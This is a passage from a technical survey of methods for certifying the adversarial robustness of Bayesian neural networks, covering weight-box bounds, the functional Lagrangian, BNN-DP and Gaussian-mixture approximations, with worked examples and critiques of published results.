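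Decision robustness requires ŷ(x) to lie in S for every x in T. It either holds or fails, whereas P_safe is a probability. Wicker (2021) defined decision robustness in *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* and estimated it statistically. Wicker and colleagues published certified bounds two years later.

### Robust decisions from fragile networks, and the reverse

Suppose a two-class BNN consists of ten equally likely networks, and T contains ten images of the same class. Each network misclassifies a different image, giving the correct class a probability of 0.1 on that image and 0.9 on the other nine. No network is correct on all of T, so P_safe is 0. But the mean probability of the correct class is (9 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.82 on every image, so the BNN's decision is correct on all ten.

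Now let T be a single image. Suppose 80% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and the other 20% give it 0.05. P_safe is 0.8, but the mean is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.45, and the BNN predicts the wrong class. Even a P_safe of 0.99 does not guarantee a correct prediction. If 99% of the networks give the correct class 0.501 and the rest give it 0, the mean is 0.496.

The two properties differ because P_safe is only the probability that a network is safe, while the average also depends on how confident the networks are. Under a stricter definition of safety, in which a network must give class c a probability of at least p throughout T, the mean probability of c is at least p · P_safe. With two classes, this requirement is the linear constraint y_c − y_k ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)), so the methods for P_safe apply unchanged. For p = 0.9, the score for c must be at least 2.2 higher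 than the other score. If P_safe is certified to be at least 0.6, the mean probability of c is at least 0.54.

### Bounding the mean with weight boxes

The bound of Wicker and colleagues works directly with the mean. Let J₁, …, J_n be disjoint weight boxes, which need not be safe, and let u = 1 − Σ P(J_i) be the posterior probability outside all of them. For any input x, the mean softmax probability of class c splits into

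E[σ_c(f^w(x))] = Σ_i ∫_{J_i} σ_c(f^w(x)) q(w) dw + ∫_outside σ_c(f^w(x)) q(w) dw.

Let m_i be the lowest value of σ_c(f^w(x)) for any w in J_i and any x in T, and let M_i be the highest. The integral over J_i is at least P(J_i) m_i and at most P(J_i) M_i. Nothing is known about the networks outside the boxes except that a softmax probability lies between 0 and 1. For every x in T, the mean therefore lies between

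D_c^L = Σ_i P(J_i) m_i and D_c^U = Σ_i P(J_i) M_i + u.

Bound propagation gives an interval for each score, from which the verifier computes a safe substitute for m_i. It uses the lowest score for class c and the highest for every other class:

exp(y_c^L) / ( exp(y_c^L) + Σ_{k≠c} exp(y_k^U) ).

Swapping lower and upper scores gives a substitute for M_i. The decision is c throughout T if D_c^L exceeds D_k^U for every other class k. A value of D_c^L above 0.5 is enough, because the means add up to 1 across classes.

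For example, take a two-class BNN with scores y₁ = wx and y₂ = 0, so that the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The weight has a Gaussian posterior with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and x ranges over [0.9, 1.1]. Three boxes give these values:

| Weight w | Posterior probability | Lowest probability of class 1 | Highest probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.1359 | 0.711 | 0.839 |
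| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.6827 | 0.794 | 0.940 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 0.1359 | 0.905 | 0.964 |
| elsewhere | 0.0455 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each lowest value by its posterior probability and adding the results gives D₁^L = 0.762. Doing the same with the highest values gives D₁^U = 0.932. The BNN therefore chooses class 1 for every x in T. The true mean ranges from about 0.85 to about 0.89, and using more and narrower boxes would bring the bounds closer to that range.

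This sum is valid only if the boxes are disjoint. The 2023 paper includes a correction for overlaps, but the printed inequality compares the correction with a sum that still counts overlaps more than once, so it doesn't establish a bound on the mean. For a lower bound, subtracting the probability of each pair's overlap times the smaller of the two boxes' minimum values is enough.

The certificate applies to the exact posterior mean, but a deployed system averages a finite number of draws. In the example, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the average of 50 fresh draws falls below 0.5 at a given input with probability at most 0.001. If the system keeps the same 50 networks for every query, an attacker can search T for an input where their average falls below 0.5. The verifier should then treat the 50 networks as the whole posterior and bound their average directly.

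### Networks that fail on different inputs

The bound uses a separate worst-case input for each box, although all networks in a real average receive the same input. It therefore loses much of the benefit of averaging. In the example with ten networks and ten images, each network's lowest value is 0.1, so D^L is also 0.1, while the true minimum of the average is 0.82.

Splitting T solves this problem. A decision is robust on T exactly when it is robust on every piece of T, so the verifier can check the ten images one at a time and obtain 0.82 for each. However, splitting is practical only when T has few coordinates, and an image has hundreds or thousands. P_safe also doesn't divide as simply, because the same network must be safe on all the pieces.

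### Why regression needs something more

Wicker and colleagues' formula multiplies u by the lowest and highest values the final activation can take. They write that replacing the softmax with the identity function gives the regression bound, but for the identity function these values are −∞ and +∞. A finite number of bounded boxes always leaves some of a Gaussian posterior uncovered, so the formula returns an infinite interval. The paper gives no finite replacement, and its two regression studies, on concrete strength and power-plant output, report only P_safe.

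Ignoring the uncovered part is unsafe even when u is small. If networks with a total probability of one in a million output a billion, they add 1,000 to the mean.

The formula works for a posterior from HMC if the verifier checks every weight vector on the list, because u is then 0. A system that reports the median also avoids the problem. Suppose three boxes each hold 0.3 of the posterior, with lowest outputs of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and the remaining 0.1 is uncovered. Even if all the uncovered networks output −∞, at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 of the probability lies below 2.1, so the median is at least 2.1. The rule in the paper's appendix, which requires u to be below 0.5, stops one box earlier and gives 2.0.

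The mean can be bounded too, although neither version of the paper does so. If V is an upper limit on the mean squared output for every x in T, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the uncovered networks contribute at most √(uV) to the mean in either direction. Take y = wx with x in [0, 1], where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. The box from 0.9 to 1.1 holds 0.9545 of the posterior and V is 1.0025, so the mean output is at most

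0.9545 × 1.1 + √(0.0455 × 1.0025) ≈ 1.26.

The true maximum is 1. For a ReLU network without biases and with independent Gaussian weights, we can get a valid V by summing μ² + σ² over the weights in each layer, multiplying the sums for all layers together, and multiplying the result by the largest squared length of an input in T. This product can be very large in a deep network, and the boxes must then cover almost the whole posterior.

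### Forty networks for collision avoidance

The largest study in the 2023 paper concerns horizontal collision avoidance. The system observes an approaching aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Wicker and colleagues followed the benchmark's original design, dividing the encounters into 40 datasets, and trained a BNN with 125 hidden neurons on each. The system was 92% accurate.

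They then divided the input space into about 1.8 million regions, matched to the spacing of the reference labels. An output counted as safe if the correct advisory ranked first. The main results concern P_safe rather than the averaged decision, and use the thresholds of 0.98 for safe regions and 0.05 for unsafe ones.

| Correct advisory | Regions | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | BNNs involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
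| Clear of conflict | 795,853 | 77.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% | 35 |
| Weak left | 324,443 | 79.3% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 21 |
| Weak right | 323,175 | 79.7% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 21 |
| Strong left | 178,853 | 53.4% | 34.0% | 12.5% | 31 |
| Strong right | 189,991 | 55.0% | 37.0% | 7.9% | 31 |
| All | 1,812,315 | 74.0% | 20.6% | 5.9% | 40 |

The published counts of safe, unsafe and undecided regions add up to 10,987 more than the stated total. Almost all of the excess is in the strong-left row. The percentages in that row fit a total of 189,763 regions, so its printed total of 178,853 is probably a misprint.

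Wicker and colleagues subtract 74% from the accuracy of 92% and conclude that about 18% of the system's decisions were correct but not robust. That 18% includes undecided regions, some of which may be safe. If the results are taken at face value, the share of correct but unsafe decisions is between about 12% and 18%.

Strong turns did much worse than the other advisories. Wicker and colleagues suspect that the system had too few examples of them. Results on handwritten digits in Wicker's thesis offer some support, since the amount of training data for a class correlated strongly with certifiable robustness. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because weak turns also cover far fewer regions than "clear of conflict" and yet have a slightly higher safe share.

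For the averaged decision, Wicker and colleagues used larger regions, extending 0.125 either way along every input coordinate, and left space between them to save time. For VI, the upper and lower bounds on the mean probability of the correct advisory differed by 0.08 on average, with differences ranging from 0.035 to about 0.16. For HMC, they differed by 0.11 on average and by 0.72 at most, but the lower bounds were higher on average than VI's. Wicker and colleagues suggest that the large differences arise because HMC's predictions are more uncertain where data are scarce.

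### Settings that cannot produce the published bounds

The study's stated settings, five boxes per region with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, cannot give a lower bound of 0.98 on P_safe, as the arithmetic for 1,000 weights showed earlier. That check is independent and does not appear in the paper. With four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs, each network in fact has 1,255 weights and biases, so the best possible box of this size holds

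0.98758^1255 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

of the posterior, and five hold at most 8 × 10⁻⁷. With the paper's own count of about 5,000 weights, they would hold far less.

The VI results for the averaged decision have the same problem. Since M_i is never below m_i, the gap between D^U and D^L is always at least u. With five boxes of this size, the gap must exceed 0.999999. However, the smallest published gap is 0.035, which is possible only if the boxes hold at least 96.5% of the posterior. This objection does not apply to the HMC results if the verifier checked the whole list of weight vectors.

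The paper's appendix on overlapping boxes doesn't explain the difference, because overlaps can only reduce the total probability that five boxes cover. A mistake in the signs couldn't produce 0.98 either. Five boxes and all their intersections make 31 terms, none larger than the probability of a single box, so adding every term would give less than 0.000005.

Taking the pseudocode literally and multiplying the margin by the variance instead of the standard deviation does not help either. The prior variance was 0.5, and training normally makes the posterior variance smaller. The boxes would then extend less than 1.8 standard deviations and contain even less posterior probability.

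The 2020 programming error, which multiplied merged intervals across the weights, would inflate the result enormously, but not by enough. With five random boxes of the stated size, all certified, the program with this error would typically return about 0.09.

Alternatively, the reported settings may contain a mistake. One box centred on the mean would hold 0.98 of the posterior if its margin were about 4.3 standard deviations. Wicker and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy in the 2024 version of the paper, which omits the table of 1.8 million regions. The cause remains unexplained, and the 74% figure cannot be treated as a certified result.

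The 2024 version replaces the table with curves averaged over 1,000 test inputs. In these curves, the lower bounds on both P_safe and the averaged decision rise with more boxes and wider margins. HMC needs many more samples than VI because each HMC sample covers only its own small share of the posterior.

### Certifying that a network is unsure

An upper bound on the mean can prove that a BNN is uncertain. If D_k^U is below a chosen threshold for every class k, no permitted change to the input can make the BNN confident. This is useful for inputs unlike anything in the training data, where a confident answer would be misleading.

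The averaged prediction can have low confidence because every network does, or because the networks assign high probability to different classes. The second case is harder to certify. If an attacker can make each network confident in any class, but needs a different input for each network, every D_k^U will be high even though no single input makes the average high.

Wicker and colleagues tested such certificates on a convolutional BNN with about 471,000 parameters that distinguishes two German traffic signs, a 50 km/h limit and a construction warning. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 2/255. They reported 53.8% of 250 test images as certified correct. The lower bound on the mean probability of the correct class was 0.81 for one speed-limit sign.

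They counted the BNN as uncertain if neither class could reach a mean probability of 0.55. By this criterion they certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten signs from other countries. Ten signs of each kind are too few to estimate reliably how often the method would succeed on a wider range of images.

Wicker and colleagues obtained these results with a BNN trained specifically for robustness, and this training lowered its accuracy on test images to 72%. A BNN with standard training reached 98%, but they could not certify either correctness or uncertainty for any image they tested.

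A second study used a BNN with 128 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. Over 1,000 test images, the average lower bound for the correct class stayed above 0.5 for changes of up to 0.075 per pixel. The BNN was also tested on 1,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. It never gave a class more than about 0.25 on the unaltered pictures, and Wicker and colleagues report that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel could raise this to 0.4. At 0.10, the bounds guaranteed nothing. These limits apply to averages over many images, so individual images may not have a certificate.

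The stated settings again rule out the published values. D^L cannot exceed the total posterior probability of the boxes, so a lower bound of 0.81 requires boxes that hold at least 81% of the posterior. The digit study used five boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations over about 102,000 weights, and the traffic-sign study used three boxes of ±3 standard deviations over 471,000 weights. In both cases, the boxes hold less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the posterior.

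The uncertainty certificates for traffic signs require the boxes to cover even more of the posterior. In each box, the highest probabilities of the two classes add up to at least 1. The posterior probability u outside the boxes counts in full towards both upper bounds, so the two bounds add up to at least 1 + u. If both are below 0.55, the boxes must hold more than 90% of the posterior.

Wicker and colleagues also checked their bounds on one digit by running a 25-step attack 100 times, trying to lower the mean probability of the correct class. Every result fell between the bounds. This doesn't show that the bounds are valid, because a bound computed from too much posterior probability can still lie beyond any value an attack finds.

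The 2024 version uses a more accurate traffic-sign classifier. It distinguishes three signs with 96% accuracy, but the robustness bounds are useful only for changes of up to 0.001, about an eighth of the earlier 2/255. The certificates of uncertainty cover changes of a similar size.

The experiments also included a convolutional BNN that classified chest X-rays as normal or showing pneumonia. The lower bounds on its averaged decision fell as the image resolution rose, because bound propagation lost more precision, but they were still non-trivial at 128 × 128 pixels (16,384 inputs). The unfamiliar inputs were images of digits and clothing, and the BNN counted as uncertain if no class could reach a probability of 0.8. For very small changes to these images, the method could certify uncertainty for many more digits than pictures of clothing. At 224 × 224 pixels, it could not do so for either.

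A high rate of certified uncertainty does not by itself show that a BNN recognises unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability for every image would pass all of these tests. The rate is informative only if the same BNN, with the same threshold, is confident on images of the kind it was trained to classify.

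## Methods that do not enumerate weight boxes

A weight box is safe only if it excludes every unsafe combination of weights, however unlikely. In the earlier linear network with 256 weights, the best box therefore contained only about 10⁻¹³⁷ of the posterior probability. The output of that network is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 16σ, so we can directly calculate its average or the probability of any range of outputs. Two methods extend this kind of calculation to non-linear networks by averaging over the weights of one layer at a time. They bound the mean output or the mean softmax probability for every input in T, so they certify decision robustness rather than P_safe.

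### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, call their method the functional Lagrangian. In ordinary optimisation, a Lagrange multiplier is a number that sets the penalty for violating a constraint. Here, the constraint is that the distribution of each layer's output must follow from that of the previous layer's output. This is a separate condition for every possible output vector, so the multiplier must be a function of that vector.

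Let x₀ be the input, let x₁, …, x_K be the outputs of successive layers, and let c(x_K) be the quantity of interest. For a classifier, c could be the softmax probability of a wrong class minus that of the correct one. If the mean of c is negative for every wrong class and every input in T, the decision is robust.

Now choose any functions λ₁, …, λ_K. Then

E[c(x_K)] = E[λ₁(x₁)] + Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} E[λ_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) − λ_k(x_k)] + E[c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)],

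because every λ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. An average can't exceed a maximum, so E[c(x_K)] is at most

max over x₀ of E[λ₁(x₁) | x₀]
+ Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} max over x_k of ( E[λ_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) | x_k] − λ_k(x_k) )
+ max over x_K of ( c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K) ).

This bound holds for any choice of multipliers. If the weights of different layers are independent, each maximum involves the weights of at most one layer, and the method averages over those weights. The drawback is that each maximum may be attained at a different x_k, even one that the previous layer would almost never produce.

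The bound is exact when λ_K = c and each earlier λ_k(x) is the average of λ_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) given x_k = x. All terms except the first are then zero, and the first is the true maximum. Finding these functions is as hard as the original problem, so Berrada and colleagues search within simpler families of functions.

### One hidden neuron in numbers

An example is the network y = v · ReLU(wx + b), with x between −1 and 1 and independent Gaussian parameters. The weight w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, the bias b has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8, and the output weight v has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The highest mean output over T is 2.17, at x = 1.

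Suppose we clip every parameter to within three standard deviations of its mean. The resulting weight box contains the network with w = 2.8, b = 2.4 and v = 3.5, which outputs 18.2 at x = 1. Any valid upper bound for the whole box is therefore at least 18.2.

For the functional Lagrangian, ζ = wx + b denotes the output of the first layer. Choosing λ₂(y) = y makes the last term zero. The first layer gets a linear multiplier, λ₁(ζ) = θζ with θ ≥ 0. Since ζ has mean x, the first term is at most θ. In the middle term, v has mean 2 and ζ lies between −5.2 and 5.2, so the method maximises 2·ReLU(ζ) − θζ over that interval. The maximum is the larger of 5.2(2 − θ) and 5.2θ. The total is smallest at θ = 1, where it equals 1 + 5.2 = 6.2.

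This is far better than 18.2 because the method averages v instead of taking its worst value. The remaining error comes from the middle term, which allows ζ to be at either end of its range. The multiplier λ₁(ζ) = 2·ReLU(ζ) removes this error and gives the true maximum, about 2.2.

The paper's worked example contains a mistake. It gives 0.37 as an upper bound on the mean of e^(−X) for a random X between 0 and 1, but e^(−X) never falls below e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 on that interval. The calculation used the mean of a Gaussian before truncation. The true mean of e^(−X) is 0.607, and a linear multiplier with the correct mean of X gives an upper bound of 0.66. The mistake does not affect the general theorem.

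### Which multipliers are practical

With linear multipliers, the maximum for each intermediate layer depends only on the average weights and splits into a separate problem for each neuron, with a closed-form solution for common activation functions. Berrada and colleagues show that, for a network with fixed weights, this reduces to a Lagrangian method from 2018. Quadratic multipliers also account for the variances and lead to semidefinite programs, which are convex but take more computation. For random inputs, adding an exponential term lets the bound use information about the tails of the noise.

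The softmax makes the last layer's maximization problem non-convex. Berrada and colleagues solve it by checking every combination of class scores in which each score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. There are 3^d combinations for d classes, or 59,049 for ten classes.

Gradient descent adjusts the multipliers to tighten the bound. The algorithm may solve the inner maximisations approximately during this search, but the final evaluation must use their exact values or proven upper bounds.

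### What clipping does to the guarantee

The maxima run over bounded ranges, so each layer's output must be bounded. Dropout meets this condition as is, because each weight takes only two values. A Gaussian posterior must be clipped to meet it. In the example, the linear-multiplier bound grows from 6.2 to 9 when the clipping limit moves from three to five standard deviations, and it is infinite without clipping.

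Berrada and colleagues clip their Gaussian posteriors at three standard deviations. Their certificate is valid for the clipped BNN, which a user could deploy by redrawing each weight that falls outside its range, about one in 370. But the certificate does not apply to the original posterior. For the digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons and about 102,000 parameters, the clipped range contains less than 10⁻¹¹⁹ of the Gaussian posterior's probability.

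Clipping at five standard deviations would keep about 94% of the posterior for the same network. The missing 6% could change a mean softmax probability by at most 0.06, which the verifier could allow for. In regression, the effect of the missing 6% has no such automatic limit, and the same problem affects the weight-box bound on the mean.

### Results with the functional Lagrangian

Berrada and colleagues tested the six MNIST networks from Wicker and colleagues' 2020 paper, on 500 images each. The baseline used LBP to bound the outputs over the whole clipped range of weights, which amounts to a single weight box centred on the mean. The table shows the percentage of images that each method certified as robust, and the percentage that the BNN still classified correctly under attack.

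| Hidden layers | Permitted change per pixel | LBP | Functional Lagrangian | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% | 82.8% |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% | 74.8% |

The last column is an upper bound on the true share of robust images, and the method's certified share is within ten percentage points of it for five of the six networks. LBP took about 17 seconds, and optimising the multipliers added nearly nine minutes on a GPU. The result also depends on the ranges that bound propagation supplies. Replacing LBP with IBP lowered the certified share for the 1 × 512 network from 74.6% to 57.0%.

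Batten and colleagues used the same six networks, and their best weight-box algorithm gave average lower bounds on P_safe of between 0% and 74%. These bounds are probabilities under the full Gaussian posterior, averaged over images, whereas the LBP percentages are shares of images certified under a clipped posterior. For the largest network, LBP certified 39.4% of images with a box of three standard deviations, which holds less than half of the full posterior. A box would need about 5.1 standard deviations to hold half.

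In a second experiment, Berrada and colleagues detected unfamiliar images by their low softmax probabilities. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They tested a BNN with two layers of 128 neurons on telling letters from digits, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. Bound propagation guaranteed an AUC of 55.4%, and their method guaranteed 65.0%.

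For the largest convolutional network, the guarantee rose from 0% to 29.5%. This is the paper's headline improvement, but a guarantee below 50% doesn't prove that the detector is better than guessing. The network's performance under attack was 67.4%. Its randomness came from dropout in a single layer, which makes it much easier to analyse than a network in which every weight is random.

### Working backwards from the output

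The ideal multipliers of Berrada and colleagues are averages over all the later layers. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) bounds these averages directly, from above and below. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem with several stages by working backwards from the last stage.

Let W_k be the random weights and biases of layer k, and write W_k z for the pre-activations they produce from z. The function h is the identity for regression and the softmax for classification. The value functions are

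V_K(z) = E[ h(W_K z) ],
V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k( ReLU(W_{k−1} z) ) ].

V_k(z) is the mean final output when the activations at layer k are z. V₀(x) is therefore the BNN's mean output at x, and its minimum and maximum over T determine whether the prediction is robust. As in the functional Lagrangian, the weights of different layers must be independent.

Suppose that V_k has a linear upper bound. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, so the next step back only needs E[ReLU(ζ)] for each neuron's pre-activation ζ. When z is fixed, ζ is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights and so is Gaussian itself, with a mean m and a standard deviation r that depend on z. The expected ReLU then has a closed form,

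E[ReLU(ζ)] = m Φ(m/r) + r φ(m/r),

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian.

This expression is nonlinear in z, and the method needs linear bounds on it before its next step. Adams and colleagues prove that the expression is convex in z, so any tangent is a lower bound. For the upper bound, they combine a plane over the possible values of m and r with a linear upper bound on r.

In the example with one hidden neuron, v has mean 2, so V₁(z) = 2z exactly. The pre-activation has m = x and r = √(0.36x² + 0.64). The formula gives an expected ReLU of 0.083 at x = −1, 0.319 at x = 0 and 1.083 at x = 1. With a single input, the straight line through the two end values is a valid upper bound, and the tangent at 0 is a valid lower bound:

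0.319 + 0.5x ≤ E[ReLU(ζ)] ≤ 0.583 + 0.5x.

Doubling these gives 0.64 + x ≤ V₀(x) ≤ 1.17 + x. The upper bound reaches the true maximum of 2.17 at x = 1, while the linear multiplier gives 6.2 and the weight box gives at least 18.2. The lower bound of −0.36 is loose, but using the tangent at x = −1 gives the true minimum of 0.17. None of these calculations needed clipping.

### More than one hidden layer

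With several hidden layers, the later value functions are curved, and no single linear function stays close to them over an unbounded range. BNN-DP therefore divides each layer's possible values into a central box that should hold most of the probability and the region outside it, and bounds the value function on each piece with separate linear functions. Moving back one layer then requires the probability of each piece and the average activation within it.

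These boxes contain neuron values instead of weights. A layer of 512 neurons fed by another 512 has 512 values but more than 262,000 weights, so a central box can hold most of the probability with a smaller margin. More importantly, the pre-activation's distribution already accounts for the cancellation between positive and negative weights. Dividing the layers into more pieces takes time exponential in the number of neurons, but Adams and colleagues report that two pieces per hidden layer were enough in almost all their experiments.

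For the softmax, BNN-DP multiplies the lowest and highest class probabilities in each piece of the output space by the probability of that piece, then sums over the pieces. The weight-box bound on the averaged prediction uses the same sum, but over pieces of the weight space.

The method accepts Gaussian posteriors without clipping, and the weights that feed one neuron may be correlated. Adams and colleagues explain that it also extends to posteriors represented by finite sets of samples, such as those from HMC.

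The paper describes its bounds as valid for the whole posterior. For regression with one hidden layer, the formula for the expected ReLU supports this. For more hidden layers, the printed proof has two errors. First, the bound for an unbounded piece holds only if the piece starts above the neuron's mean. If the mean is 10, the variance is 1 and the piece starts at 0, the piece contributes 10 to the average, but the printed upper bound is 5.4. Second, the formula for a bounded piece leaves out the probability that the layer's other neurons fall inside it. Both errors look repairable because the appendix gives the exact integral, but the printed propositions do not establish the general guarantee.

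### Results with BNN-DP

Adams and colleagues used the functional Lagrangian, clipped at three or five standard deviations, as their baseline. One regression task, Kin8nm, uses data from a simulated robot arm with eight joints. The table gives the width of the certified interval for the mean output, averaged over 100 test points, so smaller is better.

| Hidden layers | Permitted change per input | BNN-DP | Baseline, clipped at 3 | Baseline, clipped at 5 |
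|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 512 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 6.0 | 12.6 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 | 9,421 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.0005 | 0.348 | 59,305 | 12,639 |
| 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 21.9 million | 3.4 million |

BNN-DP took an average of 13 seconds on a CPU, and the baseline took about 8. With one hidden layer, BNN-DP's intervals were about 0.04 wide whether the layer had 64 or 512 neurons. With three layers, going from 64 to 256 neurons per layer made the interval 200 times as wide, even though the permitted change was the same.

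The baseline's results for three layers look wrong because its intervals are wider when weights are clipped at three standard deviations than at five. Clipping at three standard deviations allows a smaller set of weights, so the same multipliers can't give a looser bound. This suggests that the search failed to find good multipliers, and part of BNN-DP's very large advantage may come from that failure.

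The advantage was much smaller in classification, where Adams and colleagues measured the largest change per pixel that each method could certify. For MNIST with one layer of 512 neurons, BNN-DP certified 0.0131 and the better baseline 0.0073. With three layers of 64 neurons, they certified 0.0032 and 0.0016. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by 0.0039, so neither three-layer certificate covers any altered 8-bit image.

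For convolutional networks, the baseline certified larger changes than BNN-DP. On a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers, the baseline's average was 0.00021, nearly twice BNN-DP's 0.00011. The paper calls the difference slight and attributes it to the part of the posterior that clipping removes. BNN-DP was over 100 times as fast on the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks, taking 1.8 seconds on average compared with at least 201 for the baseline.

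### Every input, but one at a time

Both methods cover all of T, but they analyze the average at each input separately, so they give no information about whether any one network is safe on all of T.

With c set to 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones, the functional Lagrangian could in principle bound the probability that a random network is safe at a given input. P_safe never exceeds this probability, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on P_safe, but a lower bound on it need not be a lower bound on P_safe. These two methods therefore can't give a certified lower bound on P_safe over a continuous region, but weight boxes can.

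### Gaussian mixtures with a proven error

In a later paper, *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) approximate the joint distribution of a BNN's outputs at several inputs by a weighted sum of Gaussians. They prove a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance between the approximation and the true distribution, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

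The first layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian for a fixed input. The method replaces this Gaussian with a finite set of points, each assigned the probability of the region closest to it, so that it can be passed through the activation function. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, two points at ±0.80 give an error of 0.60, and more points reduce it. The activation function maps each point to another point, and the next layer's Gaussian weights turn each of those into a Gaussian, which gives a mixture with one component per point. The method merges components to limit their number, then repeats the steps for the next layer while adding up bounds on the error.

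The method requires independent layers but allows correlated weights within a layer, and it works with Gaussian posteriors without clipping them. Adams and colleagues prove that the error can be made as small as the user likes for any finite set of inputs, although the computation grows with depth. The guarantee covers the joint distribution of the outputs at those inputs, including the correlations that arise because one network produces them all, but it does not cover the inputs in between.

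An error of at most ε in this distance means that the true mean output differs from the mixture's mean by at most ε. Probabilities need more care, because a tiny shift can move outputs across the boundary of S. Suppose the mixture assigns probability p to the event that the outputs at all the chosen inputs lie inside S with room to spare, so that moving them by a total distance of less than r can't make any of them unsafe. Markov's inequality then shows that a random network is safe at all of these inputs with probability at least

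p − ε²/r².

With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the correction is 0.01. If T is a finite set, the result is a lower bound on P_safe that requires no weight boxes. For a continuous region, a verifier would also have to bound how much each network's output can change between neighbouring inputs.

Later work includes *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) and *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025), which covers propagation more generally. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) uses a similar cycle of points and mixtures to predict the states of a controlled system, with time steps in place of layers. Its error bounds apply to the distribution of the state at each step, not to a BNN's outputs over a region of inputs.

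## How the posterior and its training decide what can be certified

Every method so far takes the posterior as given. But the posterior depends on training, and two BNNs with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much a verifier can prove about them.

### Why a narrow posterior is easier to certify

For the MNIST network with 128 hidden neurons, a weight box needs a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations to hold half of the posterior, however small the standard deviations are. With that margin, each weight can move by 0.000045 if its standard deviation is 0.00001, as in the six older MNIST networks, and by 0.0045 if it is 0.001, as in the two that Batten and colleagues trained.

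For an image with 100 pixels at full brightness and the rest black, the narrow box lets the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron vary by ±0.0045, and the wide box by ±0.45. If the neuron's weights have an average size of 0.03, changing all 784 pixels by 0.025 moves the pre-activation by up to 0.59. The wide box adds about 75% to that range, but the narrow box adds less than 1%, so certifying the narrow box is almost the same task as verifying one network.

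Both boxes exaggerate the real variation by the same factor. Variations in the independent weights partly cancel, so the pre-activation has a standard deviation of only 0.0001 or 0.01, in each case 45 times smaller than the half-width of the interval. With the narrow posterior, even the exaggerated interval is too small to matter.

### What a narrow posterior gives up

People choose BNNs for their uncertainty estimates, and these suffer when the posterior is very narrow. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, divide the uncertainty of an averaged prediction into two parts:

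entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + mutual information.

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Mutual information measures how much the sampled networks disagree, and it has no equivalent in an ordinary network.

In the example with standard deviations of 0.00001, suppose the squared weights into one output add up to 9. The random variation in the first layer then gives that output's score a standard deviation of at most about 0.0003. All the sampled networks give nearly the same answer, so the mutual information is almost zero. The BNN can still make low-confidence predictions, but only in the way an ordinary network can. P_safe also adds little to checking a single network, because for most images nearly all draws are safe or nearly all are unsafe.

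In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that a common choice of initial variance was often too small to give good uncertainty estimates. They multiplied it by a factor of 10 to 500 for four of their five inference methods.

A network with a wider posterior can still be certified. One such network from Batten and colleagues, with two layers of 50 neurons, had 96% accuracy and an average certified bound of 72% for changes of 0.01 per pixel. Under an attack of up to 0.05 per pixel, their two networks with wider posteriors kept 70% and 54% accuracy, compared with 0% to 42% for the six with narrow posteriors. The two groups also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of posterior width.

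Even a standard deviation of 0.001 seems too small for some weights. Dozens of border pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so the weights attached to them never affect the likelihood. Under an independent prior, both the exact posterior for such a weight and the best Gaussian that VI can find equal its prior. The prior standard deviation was 1 in the two wider networks, so these weights should have kept that value. Either they were excluded from the 0.001 figure, or training stopped far from its optimum. The posterior at that optimum would be harder to certify, because an attacker can brighten the border pixels, and each sampled network would respond to them with random weights.

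### Do BNNs resist attacks by nature?

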